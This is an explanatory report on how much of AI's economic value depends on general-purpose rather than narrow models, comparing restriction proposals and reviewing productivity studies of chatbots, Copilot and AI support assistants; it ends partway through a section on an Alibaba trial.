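# How Much of AI's Economic Value Depends on General-Purpose Models

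## What general and narrow mean, and what restriction proposals would permit

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can do many kinds of task, including ones its developers did not plan for. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Narrow AI systems do one job, such as playing chess, predicting the shape of a protein or marking suspicious areas on a mammogram. Both kinds earn money and save labour. Most fears of a catastrophe, however, concern general-purpose models, and several campaign groups, researchers and legislators have proposed rules that would restrict these models while leaving narrow systems mostly alone.

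The cost of such a rule depends on how much of AI's economic value requires general-purpose models. A hospital that uses a general model to draft discharge letters might do nearly as well with a program that does nothing else. But it might find that nobody sells such a program, or that every good one contains a general model. The last possibility matters because "narrow" can describe how developers trained a system, what the system can do, or only what its owner lets people use it for.

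### Training, ability and deployment

*Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), gives the usual definition of a narrow system: one that developers deliberately train for a particular task or small set of tasks, and must retrain before it can do anything else. Aguirre points out that a strong chess engine may play moves no human could have predicted, but it will not generally do anything except play chess. With a general model, the range of tasks it can do is also unpredictable. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, to generate text, and the model developed many capabilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended.

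A model's training is usually about as broad as its abilities, but not always. Aguirre thinks it is misleading to call language models narrow, as some people have, just because their basic training has a single objective, predicting the next piece of text. That text contains the products of many different tasks, and a model cannot predict it well without learning to do much of the work that produced it. The breadth of the data therefore matters more than the number of objectives. The line between narrow and general is blurry in any case. Aguirre lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, as narrow AI and the same company's MuZero as general-purpose AI. MuZero cannot write a sentence, but it taught itself chess, Go and a set of video games.

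A domain-locked deployment runs on a general-purpose model but keeps to one job or field. For example, a telephone company might build a support chatbot by renting a general model from a developer, writing standing instructions that keep it to bills and broken routers, connecting it to the help pages and filtering out answers on other subjects. Customers see a narrow product, but the model can still draft a contract or find a bug in a program. A customer who gets round the instructions, or an employee who deletes them, can use those abilities. A chess engine, by contrast, is a purpose-trained system with no wider abilities to unlock. An open-ended assistant such as ChatGPT runs on the same kind of model as the chatbot, with few limits on subject.

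A customer with a broken router has no reason to care which of these is answering, but a regulator who worries about what a system could do does. In a submission to the White House science office, *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), the campaign group ControlAI warns that companies might build a dangerous general-purpose model and then seek approval for only one narrow use of it. A rule based only on declared uses would permit this.

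### What the proposals would permit

*A Narrow Path* (2024), ControlAI's comprehensive plan, aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for the next 20 years. *Critique of The Narrow Path*, by the blogger starship006 (2024), lists the plan's four safety conditions: AIs may not improve other AIs, they may not be capable of breaking out of their environment, they may not be "unbounded", and their general intelligence must stay below the superhuman level.

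ControlAI's later briefing, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, uses "unbounded" more narrowly than "general". It defines unbounded AIs as systems without a safety case, which is a robust argument for why the AI will not use the capabilities that cause concern. A general model with a convincing safety case would therefore pass. How many would pass depends on how much proof the regulator requires. Aguirre holds that general models, as developers now make them, are unpredictable in principle as well as in practice. If that is right, a strict regulator would approve hardly any of them, and a plan that formally permits general models would leave little besides purpose-trained systems in use. A lenient regulator applying the same condition could leave the market almost unchanged.

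Two of the other conditions would also sacrifice some economic value. ControlAI's 2025 version of the breakout condition bars AI systems from outside networks, even with authorisation, where the regulator judges the degree or scope of access unsafe. AI agents, which carry out work by themselves with a browser or a company's software, need that kind of access. The ban on AIs that improve AIs would cover programming tools when they are used to write code for AI development. According to starship006, the plan exempts trivial functions and typing corrections by the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but bars AI from any major role in AI research. The blogger objects that many programmers already let an assistant write a function and then edit it, so nobody could say where a minor contribution becomes a major one. The objection is reasonable, and the line has become harder to draw as assistants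 have become more capable.

ControlAI's 2025 submission adds a licensing system. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications, the common measure of computing effort), and large data centres would need another kind. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would need a third kind, the application licence, and would have to declare the purpose and sector they intended to use the model for. This comes close to legally requiring domain-locking, although one application could cover several purposes and sectors.

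Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* draws the line elsewhere. It treats artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and would prohibit systems that have all three at or above the level of top human experts. Systems with one or two of the three would remain legal. *Engineering the future*, the web version of the chapter on what to build instead, gives examples of the least troubling systems: a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous, but neither general nor very capable), a small language model (general, but neither autonomous nor very capable), and the Go program AlphaGo (very capable at one game). Systems with two of the properties carry more risk and would need more careful management. Passive general "oracles" that answer questions would also be legal, as would general systems at human level. Aguirre expects society to lose little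 by accepting these limits.

Keep The Future Human proposes to enforce its restrictions through strict liability for developers who combine the three properties, regulation tiered by risk, and hard caps on computing power. An appendix on its website gives example limits of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. Aguirre estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the training limit would permit models trained with about fifty times as much computation.

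Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much lower threshold in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, though its wording changed during September 2026 in a way that affects its economic cost. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the start of the month, defined superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they introduced on 23 September sets a higher bar. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it bans systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, along with systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Aguirre had written in early 2025 that general-purpose systems were already on a par with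 typical humans across a wide variety of tasks, so a court might have counted ordinary chatbots as superintelligence under the earlier wording. The later wording makes that less likely, though people differ so much in ability that lawyers could argue for years about which humans a system has to beat.

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which according to Stan means systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, until a new federal department has staff and rules in place. After that, any company that builds or sells such systems would need a charter. The threshold is half of Aguirre's figure for GPT-4, so it would cover a repeat of a training run that OpenAI finished before March 2023. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and mentioned medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The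 same article mentions a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans. Read broadly, that describes most chatbots, since they can write a plausible lie on request. The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

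The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, wants a long global moratorium. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), many AI activities would probably stay legal, such as narrow AI for problems in biology and medicine.

Bounded AI is defined by a system's effects rather than its training or size. A bounded system is capable enough to be very useful in a chosen domain, but too limited in other respects to do great damage there or have large effects elsewhere. People must also be able to stop it in time. The test applies to the model, filters and human supervision together, so a general model could qualify in principle. But filters work only if the model lacks the ability to get around them, so adding them to a very capable model would not be enough. AlphaFold easily qualifies, but the definition is harder to apply in fields such as medical research, where the abilities that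 do good are hard to separate from those that do harm.

### Three possible rules

Behind these plans lie three simpler rules, each of which permits everything the one before it permits and something more.

| Rule | Chess engine | Support chatbot on a general model | Open-ended assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-trained systems only | Legal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Domain-locked deployments also allowed | Legal | Legal | Illegal |
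| Capped general models also allowed | Legal | Legal | Legal below the ceiling |

A capped general model is one that the law permits only below a set ceiling of capability, autonomy or computing power. A narrow-systems regime permits only purpose-trained systems, or only these and domain-locked deployments. A rule that also permits capped general models is not a narrow-systems regime, because people can still ask an assistant any question, though the assistant would be weaker.

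None of the proposals would permit only purpose-trained systems. MIRI's moratorium comes closest, but narrow AI is only one example of what it would allow. ControlAI's application licence comes closest to permitting purpose-trained systems plus domain-locked deployments. Bounded AI is similar but sets stricter requirements for the underlying model. Aguirre's plan and the Sanders and Casar bill now before Congress would both permit capped general models. *A Narrow Path* would too as written, though a strict reading of its safety-case condition would put it at the restrictive end of the range. The bill would therefore not limit AI to narrow systems, so an estimate of what that limit would cost can't be used as an estimate of the bill's cost.

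It may not even be an upper limit. The table adds capped models to domain-locked products, and the rule sets no ceiling on the models those products run on. An actual ceiling on computing power would apply to those models too. A telephone company whose chatbot runs on a frontier model could keep that model under a rule that permits domain-locked products, but might have to replace it under the bill. Ceilings on computing power also become less restrictive over time, because better algorithms and data produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

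### Retention rates and the missing comparison

The retention rate is the fraction of a measured gain that the best permitted substitute would still deliver. Suppose a clerk needs 60 minutes to write a report without AI, 40 minutes with a general assistant, and 45 minutes with the best report-writing tool the law allows. The general assistant saves 20 minutes and the permitted tool saves 15, so the retention rate is 75 per cent. The forfeited share is the fraction of total measured gains, across the whole economy or the part economists have studied, that would disappear if the best permitted substitutes replaced general-purpose models. Larger gains count for more in the forfeited share, so a poor substitute in a minor trade has little effect on it.

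The retention rate depends on the rule. A company whose gain comes from a support chatbot built on a general model would retain 100 per cent of that gain under a rule that permits domain-locked products, because it could keep the chatbot. If the rule permitted only purpose-trained systems, the company would have to find a chatbot with no general model in it, and the rate could be far lower.

The narrow tools on sale today are an imperfect guide to the best permitted substitute. They had to compete with general models for money and talent, and a ban would shift both toward them, so today's tools may understate what would be available under a ban. But developers now use general models to write the code and label the training examples for narrow ones, and a strict rule would end that help too.

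The greatest obstacle to working out a retention rate is a lack of the right experiments. Studies of AI and productivity nearly always compare people who have an AI tool with people who do not. In the clerk's case, such a study would give the time without AI (60 minutes) and with the general model (40), but not the time with a narrow substitute (45), which the retention rate requires. Even a large measured gain leaves the rate unknown, because a substitute might deliver almost all of that gain or none of it. The group without AI also usually still has some, such as a search engine and a spelling checker, so the study measures what the new tool adds to existing narrow tools, not what the best narrow tool that someone might build would add.

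The evidence comes mostly in three forms. The first is the randomised trial, in which researchers decide by lot who gets the tool. Since only chance separates the groups, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the tool. This is the most reliable way to establish cause and effect, but the results apply to the tasks, people and model in the trial, and the tasks are often short. A trial that gave a third group a narrow tool would measure the retention rate directly, but few trials include such a group.

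In a staggered rollout, a firm gives a tool to some teams earlier than to others. Researchers compare the change in output among teams that have the tool with the change over the same months among teams still waiting for it. This lets them study real work over a long period, often by thousands of people. But they have to assume that output would otherwise have changed in the same way in both groups, which is doubtful if managers gave the tool first to the teams most likely to benefit. And since the firm is rolling out one product, the comparison is again between having that product and not having it.

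A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method of scoring. It needs no workers, so researchers can run a general model and a purpose-trained system through the same tasks in an afternoon. Benchmarks are therefore the main source of direct comparisons between the two, which productivity studies lack. But a benchmark score doesn't measure how much time a tool saves. A tool that gets five more questions in a hundred wrong may be just as useful to a clerk who checks every answer anyway, but useless to one who cannot check. Researchers estimating a retention rate therefore tend to take the size of the gain from a trial or a rollout and the gap between general and narrow systems from a benchmark, and then have to guess how many minutes each benchmark point saves.

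## Writing and consulting with an unspecialised chatbot

Some of the earliest evidence that general-purpose models save labour comes from office writing, where one chatbot helped people in several occupations without being adapted to any of them. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers two writing tasks each from their own line of work. The tasks took 20 to 30 minutes and included press releases, short reports, data analysis plans and delicate emails. *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks* (Winn, 2023) gives as examples a cover letter for a grant application, an email about a reorganisation, and a plan for deciding which customers should get phone notifications.

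Everyone did the first task in their usual way. Then half of them, picked at random, signed up for ChatGPT and were allowed to use it on the second task. The others signed up for Overleaf, a document editor, so that both groups had to sign up for something, but hardly any of them used it. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, the predecessor of GPT-4. Experienced people from the same occupations graded each piece from 1 to 7 without knowing which writers had the chatbot.

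The group without ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes to finish the second task. The group with ChatGPT took 11 minutes less, or 40 per cent, and its work scored 18 per cent higher. These figures probably understate the effect of using the chatbot, since a fifth of the ChatGPT group didn't use it and between 10 and 20 per cent of the other group did. Weaker writers gained most. People with low grades on the first task gained one or two points and also saved time, while people with high grades kept their high grades and finished about ten minutes sooner.

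Hardly anyone improved on what the chatbot wrote. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer unchanged. Just over half said they had edited it, but they spent only about three minutes on the task after pasting in the text, and longer editing did not bring better grades. Graders also rated raw ChatGPT output as highly as the work of people who had used ChatGPT. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the quality of the model's first draft. A substitute that drafted press releases as well and as quickly would keep the whole gain on that task.

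The tasks suited the chatbot. None required exact facts or knowledge of a particular company, because the participants were anonymous and Noy and Zhang could not afford to have every claim checked. Each could also be explained in a short, complete instruction, unlike many requests from managers. Winn quotes Noy as expecting smaller savings in real jobs, where people have to check facts and write the prompts. In a follow-up two months later, 42 per cent of the ChatGPT group had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27 per cent of the others. In an earlier follow-up, about a third of the non-users had found it useless for their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

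### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger model on more demanding work. The researchers ran the experiment in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and released their first results that September. One group worked without AI, another had GPT-4 in a plain chat window, and a third had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to instruct it. Everyone first did a similar task unaided as a baseline.

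About half of the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. They were given 18 questions, which included requests for ten product ideas, a breakdown of the market by type of customer, a press release and an inspiring memo to staff. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more of the questions and reached the last one about 25 per cent sooner. Graders rated their answers about 32 per cent higher. The improvement was large in all four kinds of question (creative, analytical, written and persuasive). When people with experience of designing shoes regraded the answers, they found an even larger improvement.

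The consultants who had done worse on the baseline task again benefited most. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that the lower half improved by 31 per cent and the upper half by 11 per cent. Some of that difference would have appeared without AI, because people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next. Noy and Zhang avoided this problem by comparing weak writers who had ChatGPT with weak writers who did not.

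The other half of the consultants worked on a case that the researchers had designed for the model to get wrong. They had to tell a fictional chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in the interview notes, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary. Without AI, 84.5 per cent of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those with GPT-4 and the training. The consultants with AI also finished sooner, and graders found their recommendations more coherent, even when they were wrong. The training may have made people trust the model more, though the gap between the two AI groups is small enough that it could be due to chance.

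This was a single case, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues revised it several times before the experiment to make sure the model would struggle. So we can't use it to estimate how often consultants meet such cases, and newer models may well solve it. But it shows how professionals behave when a tool that is excellent at most of their work is bad at part of it.

### Why a general model's failures are hard to foresee

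Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of what a model can do a "jagged frontier", meaning that two tasks that look equally hard to a person may lie on opposite sides of it. They give several reasons why workers cannot see where this boundary lies. Models have abilities that nobody deliberately gave them, and these change with each release. Models also do well in expert fields, which encourages experts to rely on them. Their mistakes look plausible, and developers provide little guidance on where to expect them.

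A chatbot's wide range of uses makes each of these problems worse. A hospital can test a mammography program on thousands of old scans and count the errors, because it knows what the program will be used for. Nobody can test a chatbot this way for every use, because there is no list of the uses. Workers instead rely on what they have seen it do, and they judge it as they would a colleague. A person who can write a shrewd memo about a market can usually also read interview notes with care, but a shrewd memo from GPT-4 was poor evidence that it could do the same.

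These failures come from generality, and restricting general models would prevent some of them. A tool that wrote only press releases could not have misled anyone about the brands. An estimate of the forfeited share should therefore subtract the harm that general models do from the gains that would disappear with them. Domain-locking would be only a partial remedy, though, because a consulting assistant built on GPT-4 would have accepted the brand case as ordinary consulting work and given the same wrong answer, unless its makers had tested it on similar cases. Such testing is easier for a narrower product.

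### From the experiment to the working week

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a test of GPT-4 on real problems faced by staff at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. In mid-2024, 791 professionals each spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one research specialist and one person from the commercial side. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs had a GPT-4 tool. Expert evaluators scored the proposals.

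Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than individuals without it. (A standard deviation measures how widely the scores vary.) Individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher than those without it, so AI improved a person's score at least as much as a colleague did. Pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher, hardly more than individuals with AI. Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, which may have impressed the evaluators. People with AI were less likely to pick the best of their five initial ideas, doing so about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for pairs without AI. But their ideas were better to begin with, so the ones they chose were still better on average.

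Without AI, research staff working alone leaned toward technical proposals and commercial staff toward commercial ones. With AI the difference disappeared, and people who did not usually develop products gained too. The tool gave each person some of the knowledge that a colleague from the other department would have brought, which is the most important result for narrow systems. An assistant confined to marketing could not have given a marketer that technical knowledge, but one confined to developing consumer products could have, and the company would probably have lost nothing by using it for the day.

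The gains look smaller over months of ordinary work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. About half, chosen at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot, which puts a general model inside the company's email, meeting and document programs. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, ran the trial and recorded how people spent their time in these programs, but not what they wrote.

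Workers with Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, which had previously taken the average worker 11.7 hours, and answered as many conversations as they would have without it. For people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, Dillon and colleagues estimate a saving of 3.6 hours, or 31 per cent. They attribute the whole effect to these regular users, so the estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time. The two savings are about 3 and 9 per cent of a 40-hour week.

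Time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot most there. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the trial covering 56 of the firms, found that workers completed documents 12 per cent faster. In the later analysis, the average effect was under 3 per cent and could not be distinguished from zero. Only documents with several contributors showed a clear improvement, of about 14 per cent for workers with access to Copilot.

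Copilot saved much less time than chatbots did in the laboratory, partly because the experiments gave people a task that suited the model and paid them to finish it quickly and well. Copilot users had to discover which parts of their job it suited, and the median user opened it in only 39 per cent of weeks. Use also depended heavily on the employer, averaging 6 per cent of weeks at one firm and 75 per cent at another. People could change how they handled their own inbox, but shortening meetings would have required everyone's agreement, and few of their colleagues had Copilot. Some of the workers without it may have been using ChatGPT, which would make the measured difference too small. Models and habits have changed since 2024, so the trial is better evidence of what an office assistant saves in its first year than of the most it can save.

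Dillon and colleagues also cite a study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found chatbots had no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours despite widespread use. If that is right, removing the chatbots would have lost less value than the laboratory results suggest, at least at first, though the retention rate could still be high or low.

### What a weaker general model would lose

A capped general model would keep the breadth of an ordinary chatbot but lose some of its strength. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on the effect of that loss. In this study, over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions with either no AI or one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. The tasks took 26 minutes on average, and participants received 15 dollars for acceptable work and another 15 for good work.

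Across all the models, AI raised base earnings per minute by 81 per cent and grades by 18 per cent. Each additional year in a model's release date cut the time per task by about 8 per cent. Training with ten times as much computation was associated with a cut of about 6 per cent. This last result is weak, because if computation had no effect, chance would still produce a relationship that strong about 31 per cent of the time. Newer models also tend to use more computation, so some of the 6 per cent may be due to better methods.

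As a rough calculation, suppose a task takes 25 minutes without AI and 14 minutes with it, about what Merali's 81 per cent implies. With a model trained using a tenth of the computation, the task would take just under 15 minutes, and the worker would keep about 92 per cent of the time saved. With a hundredth of the computation, the worker would keep about 84 per cent. Given the uncertainty, the true loss of time savings could be zero or around three times as large.

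Translation seems to depend more on the strength of the model. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, and a tenfold increase in the model's computation made them 12.3 per cent faster. Their grades also rose, and the gains were four times larger for less skilled translators. A ceiling on model strength would therefore cause less skilled translators to lose the most.

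The consultants, analysts and managers showed no such improvement in quality. When Merali had the models do some of the tasks alone, their grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in computation, and the best models scored above 6 out of 7. But people who worked with the models scored about 4.35 whichever model they used, because they improved the drafts of weak models and made the drafts of strong ones worse. As long as people rework everything in this way, a limit on model strength slows them somewhat but doesn't lower the quality of their work. The limit would matter much more if firms let the models finish the work, because customers could then receive work graded 4 instead of 6.

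This last possibility makes it risky to apply these rates to AI agents. AI helped much less with tasks that required several steps in other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. But participants had only a text chat with little access to tools, so they carried out those steps themselves. The experiment therefore could not measure what a ceiling would cost a firm whose agents carry out such steps.

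Merali also extrapolates the 8 per cent trend and concludes that language models could raise American productivity by about 20 per cent in a decade. That figure is too high even if the trend continues. The calculation uses a formula from the economist Daron Acemoglu, which multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the saving in labour cost and by labour's share of costs. Merali enters a 175 per cent rise in output in place of the saving, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour reduces the labour cost of each task by about 64 per cent, so the formula gives a productivity gain of about 7 per cent.

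### Whether "just talking" is a narrow task

A ban on everything except purpose-trained systems would raise a harder problem than a ceiling, because it may not be possible to build a good writing tool that is narrow in this sense. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that "just talking" is not a narrow task. Unlike a chess engine, a system that talks well has to know a good deal about everything, including the people it talks to, because people talk about everything. The supplement adds that an AI trained to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, so nobody should rely on it being unable to do so.

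The supplement mainly discusses a hypothetical AI that could persuade anyone of anything, but its argument also applies to everyday writing. Announcing a new running shoe requires knowing what runners complain about, what a journalist will cut and which claims sound like boasting. Writing an email about redundancies requires some idea of how its readers will feel. Very little of this appears in a collection of press releases or personnel emails. A model learns it from the rest of what people have written, as Aguirre's argument about predicting text implies.

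Some evidence from the consultants supports this. Dell’Acqua and colleagues adjusted for the number of spelling and grammar errors in the consultants' writing, and the gain in quality from using GPT-4 barely changed. A narrow tool that corrected every such error would therefore have produced almost none of the gain, because graders were rewarding the content.

The supplement also cites economic history: IBM's chess computer Deep Blue surpassed the best human players in the 1990s without much effect on the economy, while ChatGPT made people expect a large one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the value of a narrow system depends on the value of its task. Chess is a small industry, but a machine that only drove lorries would be just as narrow as Deep Blue and extremely valuable. The better argument is that writing is a valuable task that a model does not seem able to learn through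 narrow training.

Machine translation is an awkward case for that argument, because for years before ChatGPT, developers trained translation systems on little besides texts in two languages, and millions of people found them useful. But a translator starts from a text that already contains everything to be said, whereas someone who types a two-sentence request for a press release expects the tool to supply the rest. The same distinction applies to office work. Summarising a chain of emails or marking the ones that need an answer is closer to translation, and purpose-trained systems might do it tolerably well. Copilot does both and also drafts replies, but the trial did not measure how much of the time saved on email came from each function. A strict rule might therefore preserve part of that saving while eliminating most of the gain from drafting.

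Work that needs a broad model does not necessarily need the most capable one. GPT-3.5 was broad enough to serve six occupations in early 2023, though it was far weaker than today's models. Users also do not necessarily need access to everything a broad model can do. A tool for writing grant applications may need broad knowledge of the world, but its developer can still restrict it to that task.

### Separate tools for each occupation

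If the law allowed domain-locked deployments, software companies could sell a press-release writer to marketers, an application writer to charities and a report writer to analysts, all running on one general model. On the tasks that Noy and Zhang set, these products should retain nearly all of the gain, because the same model would produce the same drafts. They might even do better. Workers who did not find ChatGPT useful complained that it lacked information about their customers or products, and a specialised product could retrieve that information from the company's files before answering (retrieval-augmented generation). Noy and Zhang suggest that organisations could build customised models to address this problem.

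However, few jobs consist of writing one kind of document. The shoe exercise alone would have required separate tools for inventing products, analysing markets, writing publicity and addressing staff. A consultant could copy the work from one tool to the next, but would have to explain the shoe again each time, and somebody would have to buy all the tools. A single product for consultants would avoid this. But consultants advise banks, hospitals and shoe companies on almost anything, so a product that could help with all of it would be very similar to ChatGPT. Widening the permitted domain therefore preserves more of the gain but makes the rule less restrictive.

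People also use chatbots for work that no one would think of licensing. After Noy and Zhang's experiment, the participants were using ChatGPT for recommendation letters, brainstorming, rough drafts of emails and replies to customers. A manager who writes three recommendation letters a year has little reason to buy a product for them, and some uses are too rare for anyone to develop one. A general assistant handles these tasks at no extra cost. If every product's purpose had to be declared in advance, as under ControlAI's application licence, workers would also lose the uses they now discover by trying things out.

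Suppose a manager spends ten hours a week writing and a general assistant saves four of them. If locked tools worked equally well but covered only the documents that take up seven of the ten hours, the manager would still save 2.8 hours, a retention rate of 70 per cent. If switching between the tools took half an hour a week, the rate would fall to about 58 per cent. A grant writer who wrote only applications would keep nearly all of the saving.

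## Customer support with a general model confined to one job

Companies were selling single-job products built on general models before ChatGPT existed, and one of the best-known studies of AI at work is about such a product. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 people who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. The customers were small businesses that asked about things like payroll and taxes. A chat lasted about 40 minutes on average, and workers spent most of that time finding out what was wrong. Those who received an AI assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour.

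### How the assistant worked

The assistant ran on GPT-3, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2020. A company specialising in support software fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a large collection of past support conversations. Each conversation was labelled with its outcome, such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took. Conversations by the top-performing workers counted for more in the training. Much of what these workers do well, such as knowing when to ask another question before proposing a solution or how to calm an angry customer, is hard to write down as rules, but a model can learn it from examples. Additional training favoured replies that expressed empathy and gave the right technical documents, and discouraged unprofessional language.

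During a chat, the assistant used the conversation so far to suggest replies and provide links to the company's internal documentation. Earlier messages could change the answer. For example, if a customer could not track employees' hours on business trips, the worker might need to fix a fault or recommend a more expensive version of the software, depending on which version the customer had mentioned.

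Only the worker saw the suggestions, which they could send, edit or ignore. On average, workers followed 38 per cent of them. The assistant offered nothing when it had too few past examples of a problem, and 30 to 40 per cent of chats normally had no suggestions.

### How the rollout identifies the effect

A simple comparison would have exaggerated the gain. Workers with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour and workers who never received it resolved 1.7, but the first group had already resolved 2.0 before they had it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used the staggered rollout to compare each worker's improvement with that of workers without the assistant. This removed the effects of lasting differences between workers and of anything that affected everyone at once, such as tax season. They also adjusted for workers getting faster with experience. These adjustments reduced the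 estimated gain from 24 per cent to 15 per cent.

The way the assistant was rolled out makes it plausible that the order in which people received it had little to do with how their output was about to change. Two employees of the AI company ran all the training sessions, the software company had paid for a limited number of users, and managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that enough people were left to answer chats. The average share of a team with access rose from 5 per cent in October 2020 to about 70 per cent in January 2021.

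Managers still chose which workers got the assistant first. As a check, the researchers predicted each worker's starting date from the date when the first person on the team got access, which should depend less on any one worker's prospects. The estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 extra problems solved an hour. A small randomised pilot gave similar results, but the researchers could not identify its control group, so they compared the 22 workers who got the assistant with everyone who had not.

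Chats became 8.5 per cent shorter, which accounts for roughly nine of the 15 percentage points. The rest came mainly from people handling more chats at the same time. On average, customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed.

### Novices, experts and outages

With the assistant, the least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36 per cent more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no increase. The best workers handled slightly more chats, but they solved a slightly smaller share of the problems and their customers were a little less satisfied. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't. The assistant probably passed on the best workers' habits, which those workers already had. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that it may also have distracted the best workers, or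 led them to accept adequate replies when they could have written better ones.

The assistant occasionally stopped working for a few minutes or hours, which made it possible to test whether workers had learned from it. During these outages, workers who had used it for a month were not much faster than before they had it, but those who had used it for three months were faster. The improvement appeared among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. The estimates are imprecise because outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats.

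If the pattern is real, workers would keep some of the gain as skill for a while after the assistant was removed. The gain would not last long in this industry. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that 60 per cent of contact-centre workers leave each year, and their replacements would have to learn without the assistant.

### Which rules would preserve the gain

This was a domain-locked deployment, so a rule that permitted such products would preserve the whole gain. A ceiling on computing power would probably preserve it too. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, by the usual rule of thumb, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. That is about a thirtieth of the 10²⁵ operations at which the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would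 start.

A rule that allowed only purpose-trained systems would ban the assistant. Whether it would eliminate the gain depends on what GPT-3 contributed beyond the company's records. The solutions, the technical documents and the top performers' manner all came from those records. A program without a general model might search the records for similar chats and show how a good worker had replied, or classify the problem and bring up the right document. It would have plenty of examples for most of the work, since half of all chats fell under two topics (payroll and taxes, and account access) and 16 topics covered over 90 per cent.

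But each of those topics includes many different problems, and the assistant helped somewhat more with less common ones. It shortened chats by about 10 per cent on the two most common topics, 14 per cent on moderately rare topics and 11 per cent on the rarest. A model already trained on a huge amount of other English text probably needs fewer examples of each problem than a program trained only on support chats. The assistant also made workers' English more fluent, especially in the Philippines, where most of them lived. A program that retrieved fluent colleagues' replies might also have done that.

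### What earlier support tools achieved

Experience with older tools suggests that a strict rule would still leave some of the gain. In 2018 Uber's support staff used COTA, a purpose-trained system that suggested the type of problem and a reply template. In randomised tests with thousands of workers, described in *COTA* (2018), these suggestions cut the time spent on each request by about 10 per cent. Customer satisfaction stayed the same or rose slightly.

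The saving is slightly larger than the GPT-3 assistant's 8.5 per cent, but that doesn't make COTA the better tool. The two companies' customers had different problems, and a template may be more useful for a disputed taxi fare than for a 40-minute investigation of payroll software. The saving does show that companies could cut support time substantially before they had general models. Support staff often send the same replies repeatedly, and automating that doesn't require a general model. *Beyond "How may I help you?"* (2018) explains that Airbnb worked on one-click replies for its own support chats in the same period, after noticing that staff kept typing or pasting the same messages.

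A trial at Alibaba comes closer to measuring what a general model adds to such tools. Customers of Taobao, its online marketplace, first meet a chatbot that chooses from a fixed set of actions. If it fails, they can reach a worker who has a searchable library of standard replies and procedures. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 fairly new workers in early 2024. About half of them, chosen at random, also received an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution. It was based on Alibaba's Qwen language models and fine-tuned for Taobao's support work.

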